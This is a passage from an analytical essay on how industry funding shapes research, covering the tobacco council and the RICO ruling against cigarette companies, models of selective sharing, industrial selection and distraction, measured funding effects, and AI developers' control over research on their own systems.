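The recovery in cigarette sales began in 1955, when the council's grant holders were only starting to publish, so their results cannot explain it. The promise of research might explain it, since smokers had been reading about it for a year, but other explanations fit just as well. Filter cigarettes, which many smokers thought were safer, grew from a small part of the market in 1953 to about half of it in 1960. The companies also advertised heavily on television, and most smokers were addicted to nicotine and would have welcomed a reason not to stop.

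Later changes are no easier to attribute. Between 1964 and 1971 the Surgeon General's report appeared, Congress required warnings on packs, broadcasters ran free anti-smoking messages, and Congress banned cigarette advertising on television and radio. Nobody can observe how those years would have gone without the council. The council's name also appeared in statements by the Tobacco Institute and by individual companies, so a researcher could not separate its effect from theirs even with perfect polling. The publicity plausibly delayed the change in belief, particularly among doctors, who received so much of it directly, but polls and sales figures cannot show by how many years.

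Polls on whether smoking is "a cause" also measure a fairly weak belief, because a smoker can agree that smoking causes cancer and still think the danger is small. Krosnick, Malhotra and colleagues (2017), in *Perceptions of health risks of cigarette smoking*, analysed national surveys and found that most people, smokers or not, underestimated how many times likelier a smoker is to get lung cancer. People's estimates of this ratio were related to whether they had started smoking and whether they had quit. In the early 1990s the economist W. Kip Viscusi had reached nearly the opposite conclusion, because people in his surveys greatly overestimated how many smokers in a hundred would get the disease. Both findings can be true, because the first concerns relative risk and the second absolute risk. Neither can show how much of the misunderstanding the companies caused.

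### The racketeering case

The US government sued the companies on 22 September 1999 under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), a 1970 law that Congress wrote mainly with organised crime in mind. The case let a court decide whether the promise of research had been part of a fraud. The government had to prove that the defendants ran an "enterprise", which can be an informal association of companies, through a pattern of at least two criminal acts from a list in the law that includes mail fraud and wire fraud. Each of these frauds requires a scheme to defraud and a letter, broadcast or other transmission that helps to carry it out. The council's routine mailings could meet the second requirement, because it sent its annual reports, and usually its grant award letters, through the US mail.

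The Justice Department's *Post-Trial Brief of the United States of America*, filed in August 2005, divided the alleged scheme into seven parts. The second was "the myth of independent research", and the others included denials that smoking harms health and that nicotine is addictive. The government argued that the companies had promised independent research into smoking and health and had then used the council for publicity and legal defence. In its earlier proposed findings, the Justice Department (2003) had grouped the companies' promotion of their own "scientific" efforts with their attacks on independent scientists. The two supported each other, because a smoker who trusted the council had less reason to believe the Surgeon General.

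The companies answered this charge in Philip Morris USA's *Corrected Post-Trial Brief of Joint Defendants* (2005). They argued that the pledges in the Frank Statement were not false when made. A broken promise is fraud only if the person who made it never meant to keep it, and from January 1954 the companies set up a council, hired a well-known biologist and paid for research. They also argued that they had kept the pledges for as long as the council existed. McAllister, their main witness on the council's work, testified about, among other things, council research that the Surgeon General's reports had cited and council papers that reported links between smoking and disease.

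The companies also argued that the government had not proved a specific intent to cheat consumers of money or property, and was trying to turn ordinary civil claims into mail fraud. They said that statements about research did not matter to anyone deciding whether to buy cigarettes, and that the letters and reports the government relied on had not furthered any fraud.

The best of these arguments, at least for the ordinary grants, was that the companies had kept their pledges. They had promised money for research, and they paid it for more than forty years. But they had also promised to put people's health first, and paying university biologists does not show that they did. The strength of the argument therefore depends partly on which pledge a reader thinks is more important.

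Judge Gladys Kessler decided the case without a jury after a nine-month trial. According to a Justice Department count reposted by the Tompkins County Health Department in New York, the government presented 58 live witnesses, more than 10,000 documents and earlier testimony from 120 other people. The companies' own files were central, and the court had to protect them. According to a Justice Department chronology, Kessler sanctioned Philip Morris over lost evidence in July 2004, after finding that eleven executives and officers "at the highest corporate level" had failed in their duty to preserve it.

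Kessler (2006) ruled against the companies in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* on 17 August 2006. In an opinion with more than 4,000 findings of fact, she found fraud in most, but not all, of the areas the government had alleged. In a later *Memorandum Opinion* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2016), she recalled that the government had proved its case by "overwhelming evidence".

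She accepted one of the companies' main historical points, that scientists had not reached a consensus on smoking and disease before 1964. She still found that the companies' campaign of false denial began in the 1950s, because they acknowledged in internal documents a link that they denied in public. A company could therefore commit fraud while the science was unsettled if it told smokers something different from what its own people believed. The private papers of men like Rodgman were important evidence of those beliefs.

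Kessler dealt with the council mainly in her account of how the companies created and ran the enterprise. She examined how the council chose its director and board, what research it paid for, and its publicity, with separate findings on the annual reports, newsletters and press releases. On these findings, the council was one of the means the companies had used to act together since 1953. She did not have to find that the grant holders' work was bad, and many of them could have first learned of the scheme from her opinion.

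### What the appeals court upheld

The companies appealed, and the D.C. Circuit upheld their liability on 22 May in *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2009). Under the usual rule, the appeals court had to accept the trial judge's findings of fact unless they were clearly wrong, even if the evidence also supported another reading. The decision is therefore a better authority on the law of fraud than on the history of the council.

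In response to the companies' legal arguments, the judges held that a half-truth can be fraud if the speaker intends it to create a false belief that benefits him at the listener's expense. Under this rule, a company could commit fraud by truthfully saying that scientists were still studying the question. The government had to prove only that a reasonable person would have considered the subject important, not that the companies' statements had caused anyone to smoke. It therefore did not have to measure the publicity's effect, which polls and sales figures had never established.

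The government had argued that the combined knowledge of a company's employees could establish its fraudulent intent. The D.C. Circuit looked instead at the individuals who made, ordered or approved a statement, though it allowed a judge to infer their intent from circumstances, including a pattern of company research that consistently supported one conclusion. This test is harder to meet than the one the government wanted, and it gives more weight to a memo addressed to a company president than to a chemist's private opinion.

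The companies had also argued that the council's mail was not fraudulent, but the court held that it did not have to be. An accurate letter can count as mail fraud if it helps to carry out a fraudulent scheme. The relevant intent is that of the person who caused the mailing, whoever wrote or posted it. A council employee could therefore mail an honest annual report and unknowingly help the companies that paid for it carry out a fraud. The court noted that an enterprise may be the "innocent vehicle" for other people's unlawful acts.

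The court also rejected the companies' constitutional defences. American law protects attempts to persuade Congress, even by companies with selfish motives, but the court held that this protection does not cover petitions based on fraud or deliberate misrepresentation.

The council itself won its appeal, for a reason unrelated to its research. Under this part of RICO, a court can act only to prevent and restrain future violations. As the companies had argued at trial, the council could not commit any because it had dissolved in 1998. The D.C. Circuit therefore ordered the trial court to dismiss the council and the Tobacco Institute from the case. The companies' liability and the findings on how they used the council still stand. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2010.

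The same limit shaped the remedies. The government asked for $2 billion a year for five years to help smokers quit, as well as money for public education, but the courts refused both because they would not order payments to repair past harm. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment and Remedial Order* banned any revival of the council and required the companies to keep their internal documents on public websites. It also required them to publish corrective statements on addiction, "light" cigarettes, the design of cigarettes to deliver nicotine, and the harm of smoking and secondhand smoke.

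The companies contested the wording and placement of the statements for years. According to *U.S. Racketeering Verdict*, a timeline by the anti-smoking group Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, the companies had until June 2018 to put the statements on their websites and until November 2018 to start putting them on packs. Signs in about 200,000 shops followed from July 2023, seventeen years after the ruling. The statements covered five subjects, none of which was the council or the promise of independent research.

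## How honest studies can add up to a misleading picture

The appeals court held that an accurate letter could help carry out a fraud. Over the past decade, philosophers of science have tried to explain how accurate research can mislead its readers, mostly with small mathematical models of scientists and the people who read their work. The models usually assume that the scientists are honest and that readers weigh the evidence correctly. Real readers are less careful, so a method that misleads readers in a model would probably mislead many real ones too, although real readers may also be more suspicious of who is sending them the evidence.

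### Passing on only the welcome results

Selective sharing means passing on real results that favour one side and leaving out the rest. Carl Thompson's 1968 instructions for the Tobacco Institute's newsletter are an example. The illustration below uses invented numbers to show how misleading this can be.

Suppose a product is either harmful or harmless, and a study of it consists of ten trials. If the product is harmful, each trial shows harm with probability 0.6. If it is harmless, each trial still shows harm with probability 0.4, because other things cause the same symptoms. The product is in fact harmful. A hundred teams each run one study honestly and publish the result.

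A reader can weigh each study by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the product is harmful divided by the probability of the same result if it is harmless. If k of the ten trials show harm, the first probability is proportional to 0.6^k × 0.4^(10−k) and the second to 0.4^k × 0.6^(10−k), so the ratio is (0.6/0.4)^(2k−10), or 1.5^(2k−10). A ratio above 1 supports harm, and one below 1 supports harmlessness. The reader can combine independent studies by multiplying their ratios.

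| Trials showing harm (k) | Studies expected out of 100 | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 or fewer | 1.2 | 0.09 or less |
| 3 | 4.2 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 11.1 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 20.1 | 1 |
| 6 | 25.1 | 2.25 |
| 7 | 21.5 | 5.06 |
| 8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| 9 or 10 | 4.6 | 25.6 or more |

About 17 of the 100 studies show harm in four trials or fewer, although nobody made a mistake. Suppose twelve of them have four harmful trials, four have three and one has two, and the company sends all 17 to a reader who is undecided. Their likelihood ratios multiply to 1.5^(−46), which puts her odds at about 126 million to one that the product is harmless. She also comes across five studies that nobody selected. If each has the average result of six harmful trials, the five together favour harm by about 58 to one, which leaves her at about 2.2 million to one that the product is harmless. She would need 23 unselected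 studies of this kind in total to become undecided again.

A reader who sees all 100 studies reaches the opposite conclusion. The average study contributes a factor of 1.5² in favour of harm, so together they contribute 1.5^200, a 36-digit number.

The first reader's only error is to treat the 17 studies as a random sample. If she knew that the company had searched through 100 studies and found only 17 like them, she would have strong evidence of harm, because a harmless product would have produced about 63.

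*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) presents a fuller model. Scientists choose between an old action, which they know succeeds half the time, and a new one that is slightly better, although they do not know this. Each scientist starts with a random degree of belief that the new action is better. In every round, those who think it is better try it a fixed number of times, share the results with the colleagues they are connected to, and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence. Policy makers do no experiments, start out sceptical of the new action, and listen to some of the scientists. A propagandist sees every result and, each round, passes on to the policy makers only those that happen to favour the old action.

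Weatherall and colleagues ran the model 1,000 times for each combination of settings and looked at the runs in which every scientist became more than 99% sure of the truth. For many settings, the policy makers in those runs moved towards near certainty in the false belief, while without the propagandist their beliefs were accurate. Weatherall and colleagues describe the process as a tug of war, in which the scientists' own reports pull the policy makers towards the truth and the propagandist pulls them away. The longer the debate lasts, the further the policy makers move towards the side with the stronger pull. A long scientific debate can therefore be bad for the public, even though earlier models found that it can help scientists avoid settling on the wrong answer.

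The propagandist does best when the difference between the two actions is small and each study has few trials, because more studies then point the wrong way by chance. If the teams in the illustration above had pooled the same 1,000 trials into ten studies of 100 trials each, each study would have had less than a 2% chance of favouring harmlessness, and the company would have had nothing to send in about 84 cases out of 100. Adding scientists does not reliably help. If each policy maker still listens to the same few, the extra scientists mainly give the propagandist more misleading results to choose from.

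In a second version, called biased production, the propagandist pays for its own studies. It uses the same methods as everyone else but withholds the unwelcome results, as Philip Morris's funders did when they kept the later urine tests out of the 1991 conference poster. The propagandist's best plan is to split its budget into the smallest possible studies. With 1,000 trials, it could run 1,000 studies of one trial each and report only the failures. This gets easier as studies get cheaper, for example because AI systems run them. Still, selective sharing was often more effective, especially when there were many scientists and the problem was hard. A large scientific community produces misleading results at no cost to the propagandist, and nobody can dismiss those results because of who funded them.

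The model can produce some of the same effect without a propagandist. Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a journalist who reports one result for each side in every round, much as US broadcasting rules required until 1987. The policy makers still moved towards the truth whenever the scientists did, but much more slowly than when the journalist reported everything. Balanced reporting never gave them more accurate beliefs than reporting two results chosen at random.

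These results depend on policy makers taking the propagandist's evidence at face value. They can even count a study twice if they hear of it from both the scientist and the propagandist. When double counting was removed, the pattern was similar but the propagandist had less influence, particularly over policy makers who listened to many scientists. Policy makers would find it hard to defend themselves by ignoring propagandists who have scientific credentials or hire people who do.

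The model fits the research on secondhand smoke better than the research on smokers. Smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer many times over, so nearly all the main studies of smokers found an increased risk, and the companies had few contrary results to share. Secondhand smoke raises a nonsmoker's risk by about a quarter. Many studies of it were too small to detect an effect of that size reliably, so some found no effect, and a propagandist could share those results. Weatherall and colleagues think their results and the historical record together give strong reasons to believe that the companies' strategy did much to delay changes in law and public attitudes. They accept that modelling alone cannot establish this, and they did not estimate the model's parameters from tobacco research.

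### Paying scientists whose methods already suit the funder

A funder can also change which studies get done. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) starts with a disaster in heart medicine. In the 1970s many cardiologists believed that irregular heartbeats set off most heart attacks, so they expected drugs that suppressed those beats to save lives. Bernard Lown at Harvard, who had proposed the idea, warned that the drugs could make the problem worse, and his group judged them by whether patients died. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle were more enthusiastic and judged the drugs by whether they reduced the irregular beats. Their method took days or weeks and cost far less than a study of survival, which took years.

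The drug companies funded researchers like Morganroth and Winkle. They organised a conference on how the US Food and Drug Administration should evaluate such drugs and arranged for Morganroth to chair it. The cheaper measure gradually became the default, even among researchers without company funding. Winkle later noticed potentially deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies, and the companies cancelled his contracts. In 1989 a large randomised trial, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, found that these drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps far more.

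Holman and Bruner point out that Morganroth held the same views before and after he took the companies' money. The companies had picked him because of his method, and their money let him publish more, write textbooks and advise the regulator. Holman and Bruner call this industrial selection. The council's ordinary grants could have worked the same way, by funding biologists who were already looking for inherited causes of cancer.

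In their model, 20 scientists compare two treatments. The better one succeeds 50% of the time and the other 45%, but each scientist's method adds its own error, so the worse treatment looks better to some of them. A company funds anyone whose method makes the worse treatment look good enough, which in the main simulations means at least three percentage points better than it really is. The money lets them run more trials in each round. Occasionally a scientist leaves, and a newcomer copies the method of someone already in the field, most likely one of the more productive scientists. The scientists the company funds therefore produce more of the evidence, and newcomers are more likely to copy their methods.

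The more money the company spent, the fewer scientists ended up using the better treatment. The funding did not change any scientist's method, and all of them reasoned correctly from their results. When everyone used the same method, the effect disappeared because the company had nobody to favour. Even without company money, a wide variety of methods could lead the group to the wrong treatment. When Holman and Bruner added a public agency that rewarded the most productive scientists, the outcome got worse, because the company's money had already raised its scientists' output. An agency that ignored company-funded trials when it judged productivity improved the outcome.

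The result comes from scientists using different methods, the field rewarding output, and the company knowing in advance whose methods suit it. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023) object in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias* that no real funder knows this in advance. In their model, the company starts out knowing nothing about 100 scientists and learns by trial and error which ones give it the results it wants. It funds at random half the time so that it keeps learning. The company still moved scientists away from the truth, and when their methods varied widely it could move most of them to the opposite conclusion.

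Their result is less alarming than it looks, because the scientists in this model update only on funded studies. A company that is the only funder therefore decides which evidence exists. When a second funder gave out money at random, the company could pull scientists to the wrong conclusion only if their methods were more varied. But the assumption they criticise was fairly realistic for tobacco. The companies' lawyers could read a scientist's published work before recommending him, as with Henry Rothschild. A funder can learn a good deal from such work without knowing anyone's exact error.

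Regulators can also limit the variety of methods that industrial selection depends on. In *Bending Pharmaceutical Science*, Beyermann argues that the rules for bringing a drug to market do this by requiring companies to produce a specific kind of evidence. A company then gains little from paying a scientist with a convenient method if the regulator will not accept the results. This protection depends on how good the required method is, and in the early 1980s the companies were trying to persuade the regulator to accept the wrong one.

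### Sound research on other causes

Distraction research can mislead even when every study is accurate and representative of its own subject. A company funds or publicises good research on another cause of the harm, and readers then focus less on the company's product. Freeborn and O'Connor (2025) describe this as a common practice in *Industrial distraction*, and stress that the research is accurate and often of high quality.

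For example, Weatherall and colleagues, following the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, describe how the council supported asbestos research by Wilhelm Hueper of the National Cancer Institute. They regard his work as methodologically sound, and it made a convincing case that asbestos causes lung cancer. Asbestos workers badly needed that research, but the tobacco companies could also use it, because it gave people an explanation for lung cancer other than cigarettes.

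A second example shows why even a careful reader might respond this way. A reader in 1954 thinks there is an even chance that smoking raises the rate of lung cancer and, independently, an even chance that polluted air does. That leaves four equally likely possibilities: both, only smoking, only air, or neither. She knows that lung cancer has risen and assumes that at least one of the two is responsible, which rules out "neither". Smoking is a cause in two of the remaining three possibilities, so her confidence that it is a cause rises to 67%. Then she reads an excellent study proving that polluted air is a cause. Smoking is a cause in only one of the two possibilities left, so her confidence falls back to 50%, an effect statisticians call "explaining away".

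Every step is correct, and the reader has learned something true, but her belief about smoking is now less accurate. She may then support clean air laws, which would do some good, and oppose limits on cigarettes.

The example also shows that the effect is limited, because her belief fell only to where it stood before she thought about the rise in lung cancer. If case-control studies and the mouse experiment had already made her 95% sure that smoking causes lung cancer, learning about polluted air would have lowered her belief only from about 97% to 95%. Distraction should therefore work best on people who have seen little direct evidence about the product, such as the smokers the companies reached through advertisements, and less well on epidemiologists.

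Her reasoning also assumes that one explanation leaves less for the other to explain. This is often wrong in medicine, where causes can reinforce each other. A smoker who works with asbestos has a far higher risk of lung cancer than someone exposed to only one, so Hueper's findings gave an asbestos worker an extra reason to stop smoking. Publicising the asbestos research as a rival explanation would have implied that the worker had less reason to stop.

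When companies fund research into causes of harm other than their products, they often choose their customers' behaviour. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) give the example of Coca-Cola, which funded research linking obesity to lack of exercise. They think social media companies similarly draw attention away from the design of their platforms by supporting research on why users share false stories and on labels that discourage sharing. Both lines of research may be worth doing, and a company might reasonably prefer research that leads to changes it can make cheaply. But if most studies in a field are about users, most of the solutions they find will be changes in what users do.

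Schöppl, in *Industry Influencing Collective Scientific Reasoning*, simulated a related strategy with a different kind of model, which avoids some limitations of the earlier ones. In one version, the industry steers scientists towards experiments that are likely to tell them little. In another, it filters its private research and passes on only misleading signals. Schöppl concludes that industry influence is a plausible threat even under highly optimistic assumptions. This is some evidence that the earlier results are not entirely due to how the other models represent scientists.

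### How large the funding effect is

The models show what could happen. To find out whether it does, researchers usually compare the conclusions of real sponsored studies with those of other studies on the same subject. The tendency of sponsored studies to favour the sponsor more often is called the funding effect.

In *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998), Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero compared 106 reviews of the research on secondhand smoke. Review articles summarise existing studies, so the reviewers had much the same evidence to draw on. Of the 31 reviews by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 (94%) concluded that secondhand smoke is not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13%). After adjusting for each article's quality, topic, year and peer-review status, the odds of a "not harmful" conclusion were about 88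 times as high for authors with industry ties. The 95% confidence interval runs from 16 to 477, so the estimate is imprecise, but even the low end is a large difference.

Barnes and Bero counted taking part in industry-sponsored events as a tie, as well as direct payment. Some authors may therefore have had a tie because they already doubted the harm, which weakens the claim that money changed what they wrote but fits industrial selection. Either way, a doctor who read several of these reviews would have received the same slanted picture.

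In *Industry-Funded Research and Conflict of Interest* (1996), Barnes and Bero compared projects that had the same funder but were chosen in different ways. The funder was the Center for Indoor Air Research, which Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard founded in 1988 as more places were restricting indoor smoking. It had two kinds of project, much like the council's grants-in-aid and Special Projects. Outside scientists reviewed the applications for one kind, while the companies' executives approved the other directly. The projects that the executives chose were more likely to be about tobacco smoke, to go to scientists who already had ties to the industry, and to support the companies' position. Most of the peer-reviewed projects dealt with other indoor pollutants.

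The comparison suggests that the choice of projects matters as well as the source of the money. But the two groups of projects addressed different questions, which explains part of the difference in their conclusions, since a study of some other pollutant can hardly conclude that secondhand smoke is harmless. The peer-reviewed projects gave the Center a respectable list of publications and drew attention to other things in indoor air, while the executives' projects produced evidence on smoke that the companies could use. The Center closed under the 1998 Master Settlement Agreement.

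The best evidence outside tobacco comes from medicine. In the 2017 edition of *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a Cochrane systematic review, Andreas Lundh, Joel Lexchin, Barbara Mintzes and colleagues combined data from 75 papers, each of which compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favourable results on whether the treatment worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). The review found no clear difference in results on harms, but few papers had examined them, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

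This effect is much smaller than the one for secondhand smoke. One reason is probably that someone writing a review article has more freedom than someone reporting a drug trial, who must at least give a number. Regulators also examine many drug trials, but nobody did the same for reviews of secondhand smoke. A drug company also benefits from learning early that a drug does not work, while a cigarette company had no comparable reason to learn that secondhand smoke was dangerous.

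The sponsored studies in the Cochrane review did about as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who receives the treatment. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto take this as a sign that the bias does not come from scientific misconduct. They list other ways it could enter: comparing a new drug with an unsuitable dose of the old one, measuring a convenient substitute for what patients care about, leaving negative results unpublished, or describing the results too favourably. Some direct evidence supports the last of these, since the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed with their own results less often than those of other studies did (a ratio of 0.83).

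The choice of statistical standards can have a similar effect. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare several papers by researchers at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. A paper on the platform's benefits for well-being used a lenient standard, which accepts a result that chance alone would produce up to 10% of the time. Collaborations on possible harms around the 2020 US election used a stricter standard that adjusts for the number of comparisons. One of their results was a 2.6% reduction in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform. Its p-value of 0.015 would have passed the lenient standard, but the adjustment raised it to 0.076, and the researchers treated the result as not significant. The adjustment is good practice, but being strict about harms and lenient about benefits creates a bias that a referee who reads only one of the papers cannot see.

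### Company ties in social media research

The newest large measurement is *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, a January 2026 preprint by Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues. They looked at 295 papers by 1,210 authors in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. They searched public records for every year in which an author had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received money from them or collaborated with their employees. They then counted the ties that fell within each journal's disclosure period for competing interests, which ranges from three to five years.

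They found such ties for 49% of the papers, but a reader could have identified a tie from the published paper for only 20%. Among the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie. Only 21% of the authors had any ties, and the top tenth of authors accounted for 79% of all the years of company funding and collaboration. Authors with three or more of these papers were likely to have a tie, and those with six or more almost always did. Industrial selection would produce this pattern, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they cannot tell whether ties help scientists become prominent or prominent scientists attract ties.

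Many editors and reviewers also had company ties. About a third of the 80 academic editors had one, and none of the published papers disclosed it. Among the 82 reviewers who had let journals publish their names, about 30% had a recent tie. From these figures, Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that about 80% of the papers had at least one author, editor or reviewer with a company tie. This estimate is less certain than the 49%, because it assumes that anonymous reviewers have as many ties as those who chose to be named. It may also be too low, because the editors' own CVs showed far more company funding than public records, which captured only 14% of the years in which an editor was receiving money.

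To look for signs of distraction, they sorted the papers into five topics. If companies had no effect on the choice of topic, roughly the same share of papers in each should have company ties. The shares were similar for mental health, social networks and political behaviour. Ties were unusually common in research on misinformation sharing, much of which consists of experiments on why people share false headlines, and unusually rare in research on how platforms behave as systems. The misinformation group also had nearly twice as many papers as the platform group, although each paper received about half as many citations.

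A study of what companies fund cannot by itself show why they fund it. Experiments on headlines are cheap and easy to run with a company, while research on a platform's design often needs data that the company does not want to release, so scientists with ties may have ended up in the first field for practical reasons. The definition of a tie is also broad. A scientist who once wrote a paper with a Microsoft employee counts as having a tie on a paper about Facebook, though Bak-Coleman and colleagues reasonably defend this on the grounds that journals might well expect authors to disclose it. Most importantly, they counted topics and did not compare findings, so their study measures how close the field is to the companies, not a funding effect of the kind that Lundh and colleagues found. One of its four authors, Cailin O'Connor, also helped to build the selective sharing model, so it would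 be useful for someone with no stake in these theories to repeat the study.

The figures for AI research are similar. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 58,687 papers on natural language processing, the field that produced today's chatbots. About 28% had at least one author who worked at a company, and in 2024 more than a third did. The study counted only the affiliations printed on the papers, not grants or past jobs.

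### Do companies simply back the better ideas?

Defenders of industry funding reasonably reply that a company knows its own product best and has little reason to pay for an expensive trial of a drug it expects to fail. If companies fund the trials most likely to succeed, sponsored trials will succeed more often even without bias. The Cochrane comparison cannot rule this out, because it does not account for how promising each drug looked before its trial. The companies' good judgment probably explains part of the 1.27.

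The history of sugar research gives the reply some support. In the 1960s, the sugar industry paid Harvard doctors for a review that blamed heart disease on fat. According to Zócalo Public Square's *How Powerful Interests Use Science to Sway Public Opinion*, the public health historian Gerald Oppenheimer and a co-author answered in *Science* that this was normal science. The doctors already blamed fat and had published influential research saying so. John Yudkin, the main scientist who blamed sugar, received money from the dairy and egg industries.

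This is a good answer to the charge that the sugar industry bought the doctors' opinions, but not to the charge of industrial selection, which works through scientists who already believe what they say. Yudkin's funding does not settle the matter either. Two industries with opposite interests might balance each other if they spent similar amounts, but nobody ensures that they do, and the cigarette companies had no rival industry with a comparable interest in proving them wrong.

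The best way to tell whether sponsors had better judgment or were biased is to wait until the truth is clear and see whether they were right. They were wrong about secondhand smoke. Industry-tied authors concluded in 29 reviews that it was harmless, and later evidence confirmed that it causes lung cancer. The companies that sold the heart drugs were wrong too. But these cases are famous partly because the companies were wrong. A company that funds an unpopular idea that turns out to be correct is unlikely to be remembered for corrupting science, so the known cases make sponsors look worse than they are on average.

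A company's incentives also depend on the question. A company testing whether its drug works gains from being right, because a drug that fails in a large trial has wasted a lot of money. But if it studies whether a product that already sells well is dangerous, it may lose the business by finding the correct answer. The reply is therefore much stronger for drug trials than for research on the safety of cigarettes.

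A second objection is that a paper's funding does not show whether that paper is biased. Bosten and Kleinberg stress that having a conflict of interest does not mean that a researcher acts on it, and they decline to call the ties in their data a problem in themselves. The size of the funding effect in medicine supports them. Suppose that 50 of every 100 independent trials favour a new drug. At the Cochrane ratio, about 64 of every 100 sponsored trials would do so. Even if bias caused the whole difference, 50 of those 64 would have favoured the drug without the sponsor, and a reader could not tell whether a particular trial was one of the other 14. She should trust it a little less, but she should not dismiss it. Hueper's research on asbestos was correct, though it would have failed a simple test of who supported it.

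So a disclosure statement gives a reader fairly weak evidence about the paper. It also leaves out how many studies the company had to choose from, which the reader of the 17 studies needed to know. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues give an example from Facebook, whose employees published a paper reporting that hate speech fell after the company banned several important accounts at once. Readers could see that the authors worked for Facebook. But hate speech was also falling on other platforms at the time, and Bak-Coleman and his co-authors knew of no published Facebook study of a measure that had failed. Outsiders could not tell whether this was the company's first attempt to reduce hate speech or the first that seemed to work.

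## What AI developers control in research on their own systems

Facebook could choose which results to publish because it ran the platform, held the data and employed the researchers. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, are in a similar position. The cigarette companies had less control: they could dispute the work of Wynder and Graham or of Doll and Hill but could not prevent it, because those scientists needed nothing from them. Much AI research needs something that only the developer can supply.

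### Access to models and internal data

Once a model is on sale, an outside researcher can usually test it through the company's website or its application programming interface (API), which lets other software use the model. She can show that the model gives dangerous advice or treats two groups of people differently, and anyone with an account can repeat her test. But she cannot find out how often customers run into the problem or whether the company already knew about it.

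*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) lists what AI developers keep to themselves: logs of users' conversations, reports of safety incidents, internal test results, and the data for fine-tuning (the extra training that shapes a model's behaviour). When companies give academics access, they typically limit it tightly and require approval before publication. Outside researchers can compare released models, but to study a harm that builds up over months of use, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, they have to recruit volunteers and follow them over time.

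Social media researchers have more experience of working on a company's terms. In the mid-2010s, most platforms let academics collect data through their APIs. The platforms restricted this access after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a large study of the 2020 US election for which Meta worked with a team led by two academics who already had ties to the company. Meta had to approve every experiment. The outside observer overseeing the project called this arrangement "independence by permission".

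A newer project between Meta and the Center for Open Science, a non-profit organisation that promotes transparent research, shows how the terms of access can limit what a study can find. Four laboratories will receive data about teenage users, but they may not ask for the specific content that those teenagers saw or shared. Meta's own researchers, who had looked at content, found that "eating disorder adjacent" material made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body image problems saw, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. The four laboratories could miss a result like this even if their work were careful and honest. Privacy is a real reason to withhold what a teenager has looked at, but withholding it still leaves a gap in the research.

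Outsiders also have trouble checking whether the data they receive are complete. Researchers in an earlier Meta programme, Social Science One, waited almost two years for a dataset. Several papers later, they learned that a large group of users was missing from it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found no sign that Meta had left these users out on purpose. But the researchers had no second source to compare the data with, so a deliberate omission would have been just as hard for them to detect.

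### Computing power

Training a large model, or running thousands of experiments on one, takes more specialised chips than most universities own. Academics can rent them from cloud services, but the biggest services belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also develop AI. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists the companies' control of computing power, data, expertise and money among the barriers to critical research that does not involve the industry.

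A researcher without enough chips can work on smaller models whose developers have released the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Her results may be sound, but she cannot be sure that they hold for the largest models, and the companies that develop those models can reply that they do not. She can instead accept free computing time from a developer. The developer can influence research through industrial selection, by giving the time to people whose topics it already likes, without commenting on their topics.

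Readers can learn of such a gift if the paper acknowledges it, but they cannot see which requests the company refused or how it divides its own chips between safety research and new products. That division would matter a great deal if a law required developers to devote a minimum share of their resources to safety.

### Jobs and grants

Outsiders know more about grants, because many academics list them on their CVs. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) used such lists to compare large technology companies with the tobacco industry. Its title alludes to Project Whitecoat, Philip Morris's covert effort to find European scientists who would oppose limits on secondhand smoke. Abdalla and Abdalla checked which of the 267 tenure-track research professors of computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto had received a grant or award from any of 14 companies,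 including Google, Microsoft, Facebook and OpenAI.

Of the 149 professors whose funding could be established, 77 (52%) had taken money from at least one of the companies. The funding of the other 118 could not be established, so the share for the whole group could be anywhere from 29% to 73%. Counting student fellowships and past jobs, including internships, raised the share among those with known records to 125 of 148. For professors who had published on the ethics of AI since 2015, it was 32 of 33.

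*Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) cites this last figure as a reason to doubt that university research is free of the industry's incentives. But the tables in the original paper show no sign that the companies singled out people who study ethics. The companies had given grants or awards to 19 of the 33 ethics authors with known records and to 48 of the 83 professors working on AI in general, or 58% of each group, so they seem to have funded AI researchers broadly at these four universities. A tie could also be as slight as an internship ten years earlier.

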